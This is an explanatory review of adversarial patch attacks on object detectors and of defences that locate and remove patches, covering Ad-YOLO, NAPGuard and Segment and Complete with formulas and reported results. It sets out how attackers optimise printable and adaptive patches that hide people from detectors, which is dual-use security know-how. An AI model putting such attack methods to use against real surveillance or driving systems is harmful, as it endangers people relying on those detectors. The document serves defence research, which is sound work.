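# Locating and removing adversarial patches before object detection

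## Patch attacks on object detectors and where a removal step fits

An object detector is a model that takes an image and draws a box around each object it finds, giving each box a class such as "person" or "car" and a confidence score. Self-driving cars use detectors to find pedestrians, and surveillance systems use them to find intruders. An adversarial patch is a bounded region of the image whose pixels an attacker sets freely to make the detector err. The attacker may insert the patch into an image file, or print it and hold it in front of a camera. Some defences locate the patch and blank it out before running the detector.

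### What a detector outputs and how to score it

YOLOv2 is a frequent target of patch attacks. It detects objects in one pass, whereas two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may hold an object, then classify each region and refine its box. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes how YOLOv2 shrinks the input to a grid with a resolution 32 times lower and predicts five candidate boxes per cell, so a 416 × 416 image yields 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidates. Each candidate has four numbers for the box's position and size, an objectness score $p_{\text{obj}}$, which is the probability that the box contains any object, and a score for each class. An attacker can try to change any of these numbers. For example, a patch can hide a person from the detector by lowering $p_{\text{obj}}$ far enough in every candidate that covers them.

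A benchmark scores a detector by comparing its boxes with the true ones. It measures how well two boxes match using intersection over union (IoU), the area where they overlap divided by the area they cover together. Under the usual definitions, given in *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021), a box whose IoU with a true box exceeds a threshold is a true positive (TP), a box below the threshold is a false positive (FP), and a real object without a matching box is a false negative (FN). Precision is TP/(TP + FP), the share of reported boxes that are right. Recall is TP/(TP + FN), the share of real objects that the detector found.

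Lowering the confidence threshold lets more boxes through, which raises recall and usually costs precision. Average precision (AP) condenses that trade-off, for one class, into the area under the precision-recall curve. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023) gives it as

$$AP = \int_0^1 p_{\text{interp}}(r)\,dr, \qquad p_{\text{interp}}(r) = \max_{\tilde r \ge r} p(\tilde r),$$

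where $p(\tilde r)$ is the precision at recall $\tilde r$. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. AP@0.5 sets the IoU threshold at 0.5. The main score on COCO, a widely used detection dataset, is stricter and averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, as *A Comprehensive Review of Modern Object Segmentation Approaches* (2023) notes. Patch research mostly uses 0.5.

These scores depend on evaluation settings such as the confidence threshold. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, measured the same YOLOv3 model on COCO at 55.4% mAP with a threshold of 0.001 and 40.9% with 0.5. A drop in mAP is therefore meaningful only if the baseline uses the same settings.

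### Hiding, appearing and misclassification

Patches began as an attack on image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) printed a sticker and placed it on a table next to a banana, and the classifier labeled the image "toaster" with 99% confidence. They expected the sticker to be less effective against a detector, which would report a toaster at the sticker without changing its results for the rest of the image.

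Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *DPATCH*, pasted that patch into a scene and found that Faster R-CNN still recognised all the objects. They attributed this to Faster R-CNN classifying roughly 20,000 candidate regions per image, too many for a patch designed to control a single label. So they trained a new patch, DPatch, to attack both box positions and class labels. A 40 × 40 pixel square in the top-left corner cut Faster R-CNN from 75.10% to 2.90% mAP on Pascal VOC, a dataset with 20 classes. For YOLO they report a fall from 65.7% to zero, although their per-class figures average about 3.4%.

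Attacks on detectors have three goals. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object that is there. An appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, describe appearing attacks that use patches that mimic the target object. A misclassification attack changes an object's predicted label. One patch can do several of these at once. A version of DPatch aimed at the class "tv" made Faster R-CNN report a television at the patch and miss every other object in the picture.

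The best-known hiding attack is by Thys and colleagues, who designed a cardboard patch, about 40 cm square, to hide the person holding it from a surveillance camera. They compared several objectives on photographs of pedestrians, using the detector's output on the unpatched images as the reference, so recall started at 100%. A patch of random noise reduced recall to 87.14%, minimizing the "person" score alone reduced it to 77.58%, and minimizing objectness reduced it to 26.46%. Attacks on the class score tended to make the detector label the person as something else, and one patch that targeted both class and objectness resembled a teddy bear.

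mAP falls under all three kinds of attack, so the number alone does not tell a reader which one took place. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, point out that a patch can wreck mAP simply by flooding its own location with false boxes. They consider that less dangerous than blindness, since a car that misses a pedestrian can do more harm than one that brakes for pedestrians who don't exist.

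### How an attacker computes a patch

Let $h$ be the detector, $x$ an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, $y$ the true boxes and classes, and $m$ a map with 1 at the pixels under the patch and 0 elsewhere. Pasting a patch $P$ at location $l$ gives

$$A(x, l, P) = x \odot (1 - m) + P \odot m,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. In ordinary training a developer adjusts the network's weights to make the loss $\mathcal{L}$, a measure of the detector's error, small. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the patch to make the same loss large:

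$$\hat P = \arg\max_{P}\ \mathcal{L}\big(h(A(x, l, P)),\, y\big).$$

The standard method is projected gradient descent. At each step the attacker works out, for every pixel value in the patch, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, moves it a small fixed amount $\alpha$ in that direction, and resets anything that has left the permitted range to the nearest limit. In symbols,

$$P^{t+1} = \Pi_{[0,1]}\big(P^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_{P^t}\mathcal{L})\big),$$

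with $\Pi$ for the resetting, or projection. (The method is called descent because its usual job is minimisation. Here the attacker climbs.) Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, ran 200 steps with $\alpha = 0.01$, enough for any value to cross the whole range. They drew a random location in each of 1,000 COCO images and optimised the patch for that image and that spot. Faster R-CNN fell from 49.0% mAP to 19.8% with 75 × 75 patches, 14.4% with 100 × 100 and 9.9% with 125 × 125.

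A patch of this kind is image-specific. It suits an attacker who can edit the file, and it is the harder test for a defence, because the attacker may exploit every detail of one picture. Somebody with a sticker needs a universal patch, which works across scenes the attacker has never photographed. The objective then becomes an average over images and over transformations $t$ of the patch:

$$\hat P = \arg\max_{P}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\big[\mathcal{L}(h(A(x, t, P)),\, y)\big].$$

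Lee and Kolter sampled a new image at each training step and randomly varied the patch's rotation, size, position and brightness. Their universal patch, placed at random positions, lowered YOLOv3's mAP from 55.4% to 13.8%. DPatch's objective lowered it only to 39.6% under the same conditions. The original DPatch also skipped the step that projects pixel values back into the valid colour range, so its values could fall outside that range and the patch could not have been printed.

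Printing adds further constraints. Thys and colleagues penalised colours that a common printer cannot reproduce, and they favoured smooth patterns by penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. They also trained their patches under random noise, contrast changes and rotations of up to 20 degrees. Printed patches work, but less reliably than digital ones. Zheng and colleagues filmed 30 printed patches with a phone and found that the detector's AP recovered from 60% to 85% as the distance grew to nine metres.

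All of these attackers are white-box, meaning they have the detector's weights and can compute gradients. This assumption is generous to the attacker, and newer work relaxes it. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) optimises one patch against two known detectors so that it transfers to others. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) covers attackers who can only query the detector and read its scores.

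### Why a small patch disturbs distant detections

Unlike a patch on a person's chest, DPatch sat in a corner of the image and covered no object. It still worked because each output of the network depends on an area of the input called its receptive field, and in a deep one-pass detector that area spans the whole image. This normally helps accuracy, because surroundings are informative (a blurry shape on a road is probably a vehicle), but it also gives every pixel some influence on every box.

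Saha and colleagues measured how a patch affects the detection of objects it does not touch. They put a 100 × 100 patch in the top-left corner of 416 × 416 images, covering under 6% of the area. They kept only images in which no object of the attacked class touched the patch, and discarded false boxes at the patch itself. YOLOv2's mAP still fell from 76.04% to 55.42%, with losses of about 35 points for trains and aeroplanes. Universal and image-specific patches each lowered mAP by about 20.6 points, though on slightly different image sets.

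They also tested a YOLOv2 with 1 × 1 filters in its later layers, which keep the receptive fields small. The corner patch had almost no effect on this model, which scored 59.55% mAP without the patch and 59.57% with it. This is good evidence that the attack exploits long-range influence. However, shrinking the receptive fields is a poor remedy, because the altered model lost about 17 points on clean images.

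Patches also crowd out candidate regions elsewhere in the image. Liu, Yang and colleagues found that YOLO's candidate regions were spread across the grid in clean images but concentrated in the cells under the patch in attacked ones. Patches have limited reach, however. When Lee and Kolter moved their printed patch to the side of the scene, they had to enlarge it to suppress distant objects, and it did not suppress detections with high enough confidence.

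This supports removing the patch before the detector runs. Once the patch has passed through the network, it may affect every box in the output, so there is no single box to repair. The corner experiments also suggest that removal can leave detection accuracy intact. As a control, Saha and colleagues pasted a plain white square where the patch had been, away from the objects, and mAP was 76.33%, no worse than with no square.

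### The removal front-end and how it fails

A removal front-end is a step before the detector that locates a suspected patch and overwrites it. The image $x$ first goes to a locator, which returns a patch mask $M$, a binary map with 1 at every pixel it judges to belong to a patch. The front-end then computes

$$\hat x = x \odot (1 - M),$$

which turns the marked pixels black and leaves the others as they were. The detector, with its weights unchanged, runs on $\hat x$. Some versions fill the hole with plausible content instead of black. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes this locate-and-overwrite scheme as a prevailing way to defend against physical attacks. Part of its appeal is practical, since the owner of a detector can add the step without retraining anything.

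Liu, Levine and colleagues observe that overwriting a patch loses little information when the attacker has already destroyed whatever lay under it. If the patch is faint, some of the original content survives, and overwriting discards it. Removal also can't restore what a printed patch physically covers. If a person holds a cardboard square, removal turns the square black, and the detector still has only the head and limbs to work from.

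The front-end can fail in three ways. The locator may miss the patch, so the detector receives the attack intact. It may cover only part of the patch, and the remaining pixels may still fool the detector. Or it may mark harmless pixels and blank out a real object, even when there is no attack. Adversarial clothing makes it hard to avoid the first failure without causing the third. *PBCAT* (2025) describes repeating textures that an attacker can print on cloth and tailor into an outfit. A locator that marked the whole outfit would erase most of the person the detector is supposed to find.

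Zheng and colleagues count a mask's errors pixel by pixel and score the mask with the same IoU that applies to boxes, TP/(TP + FP + FN). This can give the same score to errors with very different effects. For a 100 × 100 patch, a mask that covers half of it and nothing else scores 0.5, and so does a mask that covers all of it plus 10,000 pixels of empty sky. The first mask leaves half the patch in the image, while the extra area in the second may not harm detection at all.

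An attacker can also cause a miss deliberately. Saha and colleagues trained a network to tell whether an image contained one of their patches, and it caught 98.27% of them. They then added a term to the patch's objective that rewarded fooling this network too. The network's accuracy fell to 5.54%, and the new patches lowered YOLOv2's mAP almost as much as the old ones (to 57.66%, against 56.24%). This is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence and aims at the whole pipeline. Some front-ends contain steps with no usable gradient, such as the threshold that turns probabilities into a binary mask, but attackers can substitute an approximate gradient.

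The main alternative to removal is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the detector on attacked images with correct labels. This needs no patch locator and so avoids masking errors, but unlike removal, it requires changing the detector.

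## Adding a patch class to the detector

One way to locate a patch is to train the object detector to recognize "patch" as an additional class. Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021) did this with YOLOv2 in *Adversarial YOLO* and named the result Ad-YOLO. They had noticed that YOLOv2 is good at detecting two objects that overlap, as a person and a hand-held patch do, so Ad-YOLO should return one box around the person and a smaller one around the patch.

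### One extra number per box

YOLOv2 with $n$ classes outputs $5+n$ numbers for each candidate box, or anchor box: four for position and size, the objectness score, and one score per class. Ad-YOLO adds one number per box, the probability of the patch class, and changes only the last layer of YOLOv2. With a $P \times P$ grid and $B$ anchor boxes per cell, the output grows from $P^2B(5+n)$ numbers to $P^2B(5+n+1)$.

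With the 20 classes of Pascal VOC and five anchor boxes per cell on a 13 × 13 grid, the output grows from

$$13^2 \times 5 \times 25 = 21{,}125 \quad \text{to} \quad 13^2 \times 5 \times 26 = 21{,}970.$$

The patch class increases the detector's output by 4%, adding 845 numbers, one per anchor box. The rest of the network does the same computation as before, so the detector runs at almost the same speed.

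Ad-YOLO is trained with YOLOv2's loss plus a term for the new class. Some of the training images were clean photographs from VOC and from Inria, a pedestrian dataset, with their usual labels. The others were Inria photographs with a patch added, and a box for the patch was added to their labels. These patched images train the network to recognise the patch and to keep detecting the person behind it. Training it to keep detecting the person is adversarial training, so Ad-YOLO's results don't come from the patch class alone.

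### The Inria-Patch dataset

Ji and colleagues needed many different patches to train the patch class. Repeated attacks on one model produce similar-looking patches, so they attacked a series of models. They first trained YOLOv2 on VOC to get $M_0$. They then attacked $M_0$ with the method of Thys and colleagues, added the resulting patches to Inria images, and retrained YOLOv2 on those images together with VOC to get $M_1$. Two more rounds gave $M_2$ and $M_3$. The patches that fooled one model looked very different from those that fooled the next.

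They ran five attacks on each of the four models, each from different starting values, and saved ten patches at equal intervals during each run. The resulting 200 patches form the Inria-Patch set, of which they used 160 for training and 40 for testing.

The 40 test patches are a fairly easy test. Ten patches from one run are snapshots of the same patch at different stages of optimisation, and Ji and colleagues don't say whether they kept all the patches from a run on the same side of the training/test split. A test patch may therefore be a slightly earlier or later version of a training patch.

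### Results, and what the white-box attacker optimised

Adding the class lowers accuracy only slightly on clean images. On the VOC 2007 test set, mAP was 73.05% for YOLOv2 and 72.35% for Ad-YOLO. AP fell most for chairs, by about three points, and rose by almost four points for trains. On clean Inria test images, the AP for "person" fell from 88.13% to 86.91%. When Ji and colleagues added the 40 held-out patches to these images, Ad-YOLO detected the patches with an AP of 83.91% and the people with an AP of 77.82%. It sometimes missed a patch that overlapped other people or patches, though it still found the people.

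The headline result concerns a white-box attack. A patch optimised against YOLOv2 cut its person AP from 88.13% to 33.93%, while a patch optimised against Ad-YOLO cut Ad-YOLO's only from 86.91% to 80.31%. How much this proves depends on what the attacker was trying to do. The attack was again that of Thys and colleagues, and it minimised

$$J = \alpha J_{\text{nps}} + \beta J_{\text{tv}} + J_{\text{obj}},$$

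where $J_{\text{nps}}$ and $J_{\text{tv}}$ are that attack's printability and smoothness penalties, and $J_{\text{obj}}$ is the objectness score. No term refers to the patch class. Objectness belongs to a box whatever its class, so lowering it could also hide the patch's own box, but the attacker did not aim for that. Ji and colleagues don't report the patch AP under this attack, so a reader can't tell whether Ad-YOLO still flagged the patch.

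The attack also appears to have been weak. An attacker who can tune a patch to Ad-YOLO should do at least as well as one who reuses patches made for other models. Yet the tuned patch left person AP at 80.31%, while the 40 held-out patches, which came from attacks on $M_0$ to $M_3$, lowered it to 77.82%. Differences in patch placement might explain this, or the tuned patch may have been partly optimized to suppress its own box, which isn't necessary for hiding a person. In either case, the 80.31% is best read as performance against one particular attack. Zheng and colleagues later attacked Ad-YOLO with a loss that does include the output of the defence.

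Ji and colleagues also compared Ad-YOLO with $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$, which had trained on patched images without a patch class. Under white-box attack, these models reached a person AP of 58.62%, 56.38% and 61.65%, about 20 points or more below Ad-YOLO. This is some evidence that the extra class helps, but Ad-YOLO had also trained on more varied patches. Its training patches came from all four models, while those for $M_1$ to $M_3$ came only from earlier rounds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the class. The claim that Ad-YOLO needs no more resources than ordinary training doesn't account for building Inria-Patch. That required training $M_1$ to $M_3$ in sequence, because each needed patches from the model before it, and each model occupied four GPUs for four days.

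A detector can resist the patches it was trained on and still be easy to attack with new ones. Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, trained a YOLOv5 detector on images containing 50 patches, with correct labels and no patch class. The attack success rate of those patches fell from 0.621 to 0.162, but new patches optimised against the retrained detector had a success rate of 0.588. Ad-YOLO also trains on a fixed set of patches, so good results on patches from the same source are weak evidence that it would resist new patches optimised against it.

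Ji and colleagues also tested printed patches in two scenes. In their photographs, YOLOv2 missed the person and Ad-YOLO found both the person and the patch, but they give no AP for these tests. *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation* extends the idea to moving robots with Ad_YOLO+, since a patch changes in scale, position and orientation as a robot's camera moves.

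### Turning the patch class into a removal step

Ad-YOLO labels the patch and still reports the person in a single pass, without altering the image. Zheng and colleagues later adapted it to remove patches so they could test it alongside other defences on 11 detectors. They turned Ad-YOLO's patch boxes into a mask, filled the masked area, and passed the image to the detector under attack. Because that detector now looks for the people, the adapted version doesn't benefit from Ad-YOLO's training to recognise people behind patches, and depends entirely on the patch boxes. On clean images, it barely lowered the average person AP across the 11 detectors, from 92.70% to 92.69%.

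Ad-YOLO failed against appearing attacks. Zheng and colleagues took a patch that makes YOLOv2 report a person and placed it in images without people, so a higher person AP meant a more successful attack. With Ad-YOLO as the front-end, person AP rose by one to three points on five of the six detectors they tested, from 10.59% to 13.25% on Faster R-CNN, for example. It barely changed on YOLOv2, going from 35.43% to 35.13%.

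Their explanation is that Ad-YOLO kept YOLOv2's ability to recognise pedestrians. The patch looks like a person to the network, so Ad-YOLO labels it "person" rather than "patch", and the front-end has nothing to mask. This explains the lack of any benefit well, but it doesn't quite explain the increase, since a front-end that masks nothing would leave the score unchanged. Zheng and colleagues describe Ad-YOLO as the only defence that made things worse, but in their results several others also raised the score on at least one detector. Ad-YOLO differs in doing so on nearly all of them.

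### NAPGuard, a detector with only one class

*NAPGuard* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) removes all of YOLOv5's object classes and trains it to detect only patches. The resulting network has no "person" class, so it can't classify a patch as a person. It runs separately from the detector it protects. In Zheng and colleagues' appearing-attack test, it cut the false-person score to about 1% or less on all six detectors.

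Wu and colleagues built NAPGuard mainly for naturalistic patches, which are adversarial patches that attackers constrain to look like an ordinary picture, such as a dog. They start from the idea that the harmful part of a patch lies in its high-frequency components, the fine detail where values change sharply from one pixel to the next. In a naturalistic patch, they argue, this detail resembles the detail in the surrounding scene, so a patch detector has less to distinguish the patch by. NAPGuard uses one step during training and another when the detector runs to address this problem.

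The training step makes ordinary patches harder to pick out. The Laplacian $\nabla^2$ measures how far each pixel differs from its neighbours, and subtracting it from an image sharpens the image:

$$G(x) = x - \nabla^2 x.$$

Sharpening adds fine detail to the whole scene, so the patch stands out less from its background. The network then trains on each image $x$ together with its sharpened copy, and minimises

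$$(1-\alpha)\,L_d + \alpha L_a + \beta L_p, \qquad L_p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert F(x_i) - F(G(x_i)) \rVert^2.$$

Here $L_d$ is the usual detection loss on the original images, $L_a$ is the same loss on the sharpened ones, and $F$ is the features that the early part of the network extracts. The term $L_p$ makes the features of the two versions more similar, so that the network relies on cues that remain after sharpening. Wu and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 10$.

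The second step blurs parts of the image before the patch detector runs. A Fourier transform splits the image into frequencies, a filter keeps only the low ones, and the inverse transform gives a smoothed image $I_{\text{low}}$. A mask $M$ then marks the pixels where $|I_{\text{low}}|$ exceeds its mean by more than two standard deviations. The front-end blurs those pixels and leaves the others alone:

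$$I_s = M \odot \text{blur}(I) + (1 - M) \odot I.$$

This is meant to smooth away natural content so that adversarial detail is easier to notice. The formula doesn't clearly do this, because it selects areas much brighter than average, which may not be the areas with the most natural content.

In the ablation tests, almost all of the benefit came from the training step. A single-class YOLOv5 without either step detected patches with an AP of 76.84%. The training step alone raised this to 91.89%, the blurring step alone to 77.19%, and the two together to 92.24%. Wu and colleagues also tried keeping high-frequency regions sharp and blurring everything else. With the training step, this reached 92.76%, slightly more than the version they adopted, so the exact choice of what to blur seems to matter little.

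### Training data and results on GAP

Ad-YOLO's training patches were not public and included no naturalistic ones, so Wu and colleagues built their own dataset, GAP. It has 9,266 images, with 5,617 for training and 3,649 for testing. The images contain 25 different patches from eight attack methods, and 15 of these patches are naturalistic. Each patch is labeled with a bounding box.

According to the supplement to *NAPGuard* (2024), only seven of the 25 patches appear in the training images: five from T-SEA, an attack designed to transfer between detectors, and two naturalistic dog patches. Roughly nine in ten training images contain T-SEA patches. The other 18 patches appear only at test time, which makes GAP a harder test of generalisation than Inria-Patch.

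Wu and colleagues retrained Ad-YOLO on GAP for comparison. They rebuilt it on YOLOv5 with 81 classes, the 80 classes of COCO plus "patch", and gave it the object labels and the clean versions of the images as well. These are the results for detecting the patch, as AP@0.5 in per cent:

| Patches in the test images | Ad-YOLO, retrained | Single-class YOLOv5 | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA (mostly seen in training) | 94.79 | 99.42 | 98.37 |
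| Thys and colleagues' patch | 47.69 | 87.83 | 96.95 |
| Patch for a cloak | 10.29 | 59.94 | 92.24 |
| Patch for a T-shirt | 35.89 | 42.07 | 69.53 |
| Repeating texture | 77.03 | 69.51 | 94.20 |
| Naturalistic, from a GAN (two dogs seen) | 34.04 | 68.00 | 88.27 |
| Naturalistic, from a diffusion model | 40.51 | 54.48 | 98.66 |
| Naturalistic, cartoon-like | 17.74 | 36.23 | 86.07 |
| All test images | 54.88 | 76.84 | 92.24 |

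GANs and diffusion models are both networks that generate pictures. The first two columns are the relevant comparison for a patch class, because both use YOLOv5 and the same patches. The single-class version did better on every type except the repeating texture. Wu and colleagues suggest that learning many object categories at once interferes with learning what makes a patch adversarial. That is plausible and fits Ad-YOLO's trouble with appearing attacks, though the extra clean images in Ad-YOLO's training could also have contributed.

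The gains from NAPGuard's two steps depend on the underlying network. On YOLOv3, they raised the AP over all test images from 74.05% to 81.77%. On YOLOv3-tiny, a much smaller version, they raised it only from 62.83% to 64.03%.

The supplement to *NAPGuard* tests removal by blacking out the boxes that NAPGuard found and comparing YOLOv5's ordinary detection AP before and after. AP rose from 1.20% to 78.86% against T-SEA, and from 35.11% to 73.29% against a naturalistic dog patch. The average gain was smaller for naturalistic patches (19 points) than for ordinary ones (44 points), partly because some naturalistic patches did little harm to begin with. With a flower patch and no defence, for example, AP was still 74.59%.

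### Patches outside the training data

The success on naturalistic patches did not carry over well to new ones. Zheng and colleagues generated naturalistic patches against each of their 11 detectors and ran NAPGuard as a removal step before detection. This raised person AP from 73.48% to 81.26% on GAN-generated dog patches, but only from 71.23% to 74.01% on dog patches from a diffusion model. Ad-YOLO raised AP by at most two points in both cases. NAPGuard's masks had an IoU of 10.59% with the GAN-generated dog patches, compared with 77.18% for T-SEA patches.

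They also dispute the reasoning behind NAPGuard. They compared the frequency content of naturalistic and ordinary patches and found little difference at high frequencies. They then measured the distance between patch types with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares sets of images using features from a trained network. Most ordinary patches were close to one another, and the naturalistic ones were farther away. In their view, a patch detector misses naturalistic patches because they are unlike its training examples, regardless of their frequencies. Both explanations may be partly right. NAPGuard's sharpening step helped a great deal on GAP, and it could have done so by varying the training images even if the theory behind it is wrong.

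If unfamiliarity is the problem, more varied training patches should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO on their own dataset, APDE, which covers 94 patch types, and held out the cloak and T-shirt patches for testing. With NAPGuard as the front-end, person AP rose from 52.21% to 73.16% on the cloak patch and from 50.21% to 70.89% on the T-shirt patch. With Ad-YOLO, it rose from 8.19% to 37.53% on the T-shirt patch, but only from 18.29% to 22.36% on the cloak patch. Retraining doesn't always help, however. In their supplement, NAPGuard got worse on both test patches after retraining on Apricot, an older set of about 1,000 images.

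Some designs from 2025 approach unfamiliar attacks differently. In *A Unified, Resilient, and Explainable Adversarial Patch Detector*, Kumar and Agarwal (2025) classify images by comparing them with learned prototypes, so a user can check which prototypes led to a decision. They report that this works on unseen patches, even after unseen kinds of image corruption. *SpaNN* (2025) addresses attacks that put several patches on one object. It checks for an attack by examining the image at a range of thresholds for saliency, a measure of how strongly each region affects the network.

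### The limit set by rectangular boxes

Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard both describe a patch by an upright rectangular box. If the patch has a different shape or is rotated, a box that covers it also covers some clean image. A circle fills 79% of the smallest square around it. A square patch turned by 45 degrees fills only half of its box, so a front-end that erases the box destroys as much clean image as patch.

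Zheng and colleagues measured a person AP with NAPGuard of 78.54% for square patches, 75.49% for circular ones and 74.09% for one in the shape of a dog. They attribute the drop to the rectangular boxes and to a training set that contained only rectangular patches. But the drop is small, and the rectangular cloak patch had by far the lowest score, 52.21%, which suggests that an unfamiliar pattern harms NAPGuard's performance more than an unfamiliar outline. Zheng and colleagues don't give the undefended AP for each shape, so part of the variation may come from the strength of the attacks.

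## Training a segmenter to mark patch pixels

A patch segmenter predicts the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch. The marked region can follow the outline of a circle or a tilted square, so a front-end doesn't have to erase the corners of a box around the patch as well. Segment and Complete (SAC), a defence by Liu, Levine and colleagues, uses such a network to mark suspicious pixels. A second step, shape completion, extends the marks to cover a whole patch before the front-end blacks it out.

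### How SAC trains its segmenter

SAC's segmenter is a U-Net, a network first designed for medical images. It shrinks the image in stages to capture each pixel's surroundings, then enlarges the result to full size, using copies of the earlier stages' outputs to restore fine detail. Liu and colleagues used a small one with 16 filters in its first layer.

Separate segmenters were trained for COCO and for xView, a dataset of overhead images. For each dataset, the training data came from attacking Faster R-CNN with projected gradient descent and saving 55,000 images, each with a 100 × 100 patch. Of these, 5,000 were set aside for validation.

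Let $M$ be the true patch mask and $\hat M$ the segmenter's map of probabilities. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy, summed over all pixels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(\hat M, M) = -\sum_{i,j}\big[M_{ij}\log \hat M_{ij} + (1-M_{ij})\log(1-\hat M_{ij})\big].$$

Only the first term of the loss applies at patch pixels, and only the second applies at clean pixels. Confident mistakes increase the loss most. A patch pixel with a predicted probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

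During training, Liu and colleagues replaced each attacked image with its clean version 30% of the time, so that the segmenter also learned not to mark pixels in clean images. Training ran for five epochs and took about three hours on one GPU.

When the defence runs, it marks every pixel whose probability exceeds 0.5. A pixel on the wrong side of that threshold contributes at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the loss, so the number of wrong pixels in the mask is at most $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}/\ln 2$. A low loss therefore ensures a nearly correct mask. Shape completion is guaranteed to cover the whole patch only if the segmenter gets few enough pixels wrong.

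### Self adversarial training

The patches in the 55,000 saved images were not optimised to fool the segmenter. An attacker who knows about the segmenter will look for a patch that it fails to mark. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the segmenter for one more epoch on patches optimised to fool it, a step they call self adversarial training.

Write $PS_\theta$ for the segmenter with weights $\theta$, and $A(x,l,P)$ for image $x$ with patch $P$ pasted at location $l$. For each image and location, the trainer first searches for the patch that makes the segmenter's error largest:

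$$\hat P(x,l) = \arg\max_{P}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(PS_\theta(A(x,l,P)),\,M\big).$$

The trainer then adjusts the weights to make the error on that patch, and on clean images, as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta\ \Big[\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(PS_\theta(x),\,\mathbf{0}\big) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{x,l}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(PS_\theta(A(x,l,\hat P(x,l))),\,M\big)\Big].$$

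Here $\mathbf{0}$ is an empty mask, the correct output for an image without a patch. Liu and colleagues set $\lambda = 0.3$, which gives attacked images 70% of the weight, and ran 200 steps of projected gradient descent for each patch.

This training works on any collection of photographs without labels, because the trainer chooses where to paste the patch and so knows the true mask. The detector doesn't appear in either formula, so the same segmenter can in principle protect any detector. This also saves computation, because each of the 200 steps runs through a small U-Net instead of a large detector. The extra epoch took eight hours on COCO and four on xView, using ten GPUs. Adversarial training of Faster R-CNN on COCO took 32 hours per epoch on the same hardware, even with only 30 steps per patch.

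This training uses patches optimised to fool only the segmenter, whereas a real attacker wants patches that fool both the segmenter and the detector. If the segmenter had a low loss on the worst possible patch at a location, its loss on every other patch there, including those that also fool the detector, would be no higher. But gradient descent may not find the worst patch, and training doesn't bring the loss to zero, so the defence's robustness to joint attacks has to be tested experimentally.

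The loss also rises when a patch makes the segmenter mark clean pixels elsewhere in the image, so training gives some protection against an attacker who wants the front-end to blank out real objects.

### How much each step contributes

Liu and colleagues tested three versions of the defence against adaptive attacks. The table gives mAP@0.5 (%) for several patch sizes (in pixels). Without an attack, mAP was 49.0% on COCO and 27.2% on xView, with or without SAC.

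| Version | COCO, 75 × 75 | COCO, 100 × 100 | COCO, 125 × 125 | xView, 50 × 50 | xView, 75 × 75 | xView, 100 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.8 | 14.4 | 9.9 | 8.4 | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| Plain segmenter | 23.3 | 18.7 | 13.1 | 16.8 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| With self adversarial training | 41.5 | 40.5 | 36.6 | 20.6 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| With shape completion as well | 43.6 | 44.0 | 39.2 | 24.4 | 23.0 | 22.1 |

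On COCO, a 100 × 100 patch lowers the undefended detector's mAP by 34.6 points, and the plain segmenter recovers only 4.3 of them. Self adversarial training recovers another 21.8 and shape completion another 3.5, so about three quarters of the mAP that SAC recovers here comes from the one epoch of self adversarial training. These figures give little support to Liu and colleagues' claim that the plain segmenter "achieves good robustness", which they attribute to the inherent robustness of segmentation networks.

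On xView, the three components contribute more evenly than on COCO. A 100 × 100 patch lowers mAP by 21.9 points, of which the plain segmenter recovers 5.8, self adversarial training 4.3 and shape completion 6.7. Self adversarial training recovers 63% of the lost mAP on COCO but only 20% on xView, so the detector's lower starting score on xView can't explain the difference.

Liu and colleagues don't offer a reason. The xView segmenter may have had less self adversarial training, since its single epoch took half as long. A weaker segmenter also leaves more gaps for shape completion to fill, and they tuned shape completion on xView images. They didn't test shape completion with the plain segmenter, so it's unclear how much it could make up for skipping self adversarial training.

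### Other shapes, fainter patches and another detector

The segmenter had been trained only on square patches with unrestricted colours, in images made to attack Faster R-CNN. Liu and colleagues changed each of these conditions in turn.

They first tested rectangular, circular, diamond, triangular and elliptical patches with about the same number of pixels as the square ones. Shape completion still assumed a square, so they erased every pixel that either the segmenter or the completed mask had marked. The defence remained strong against all five shapes, but it sometimes erased more than the patch because shape completion was fitting squares to other shapes.

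Liu and colleagues then limited how far the attacker could change each pixel, since an attacker might accept a weaker effect on the detector to make the patch harder to notice. On xView, SAC scored well above the undefended detector over a wide range of limits, but its performance fell as the patches became nearly invisible. They suggest training on fainter patches if these are a concern.

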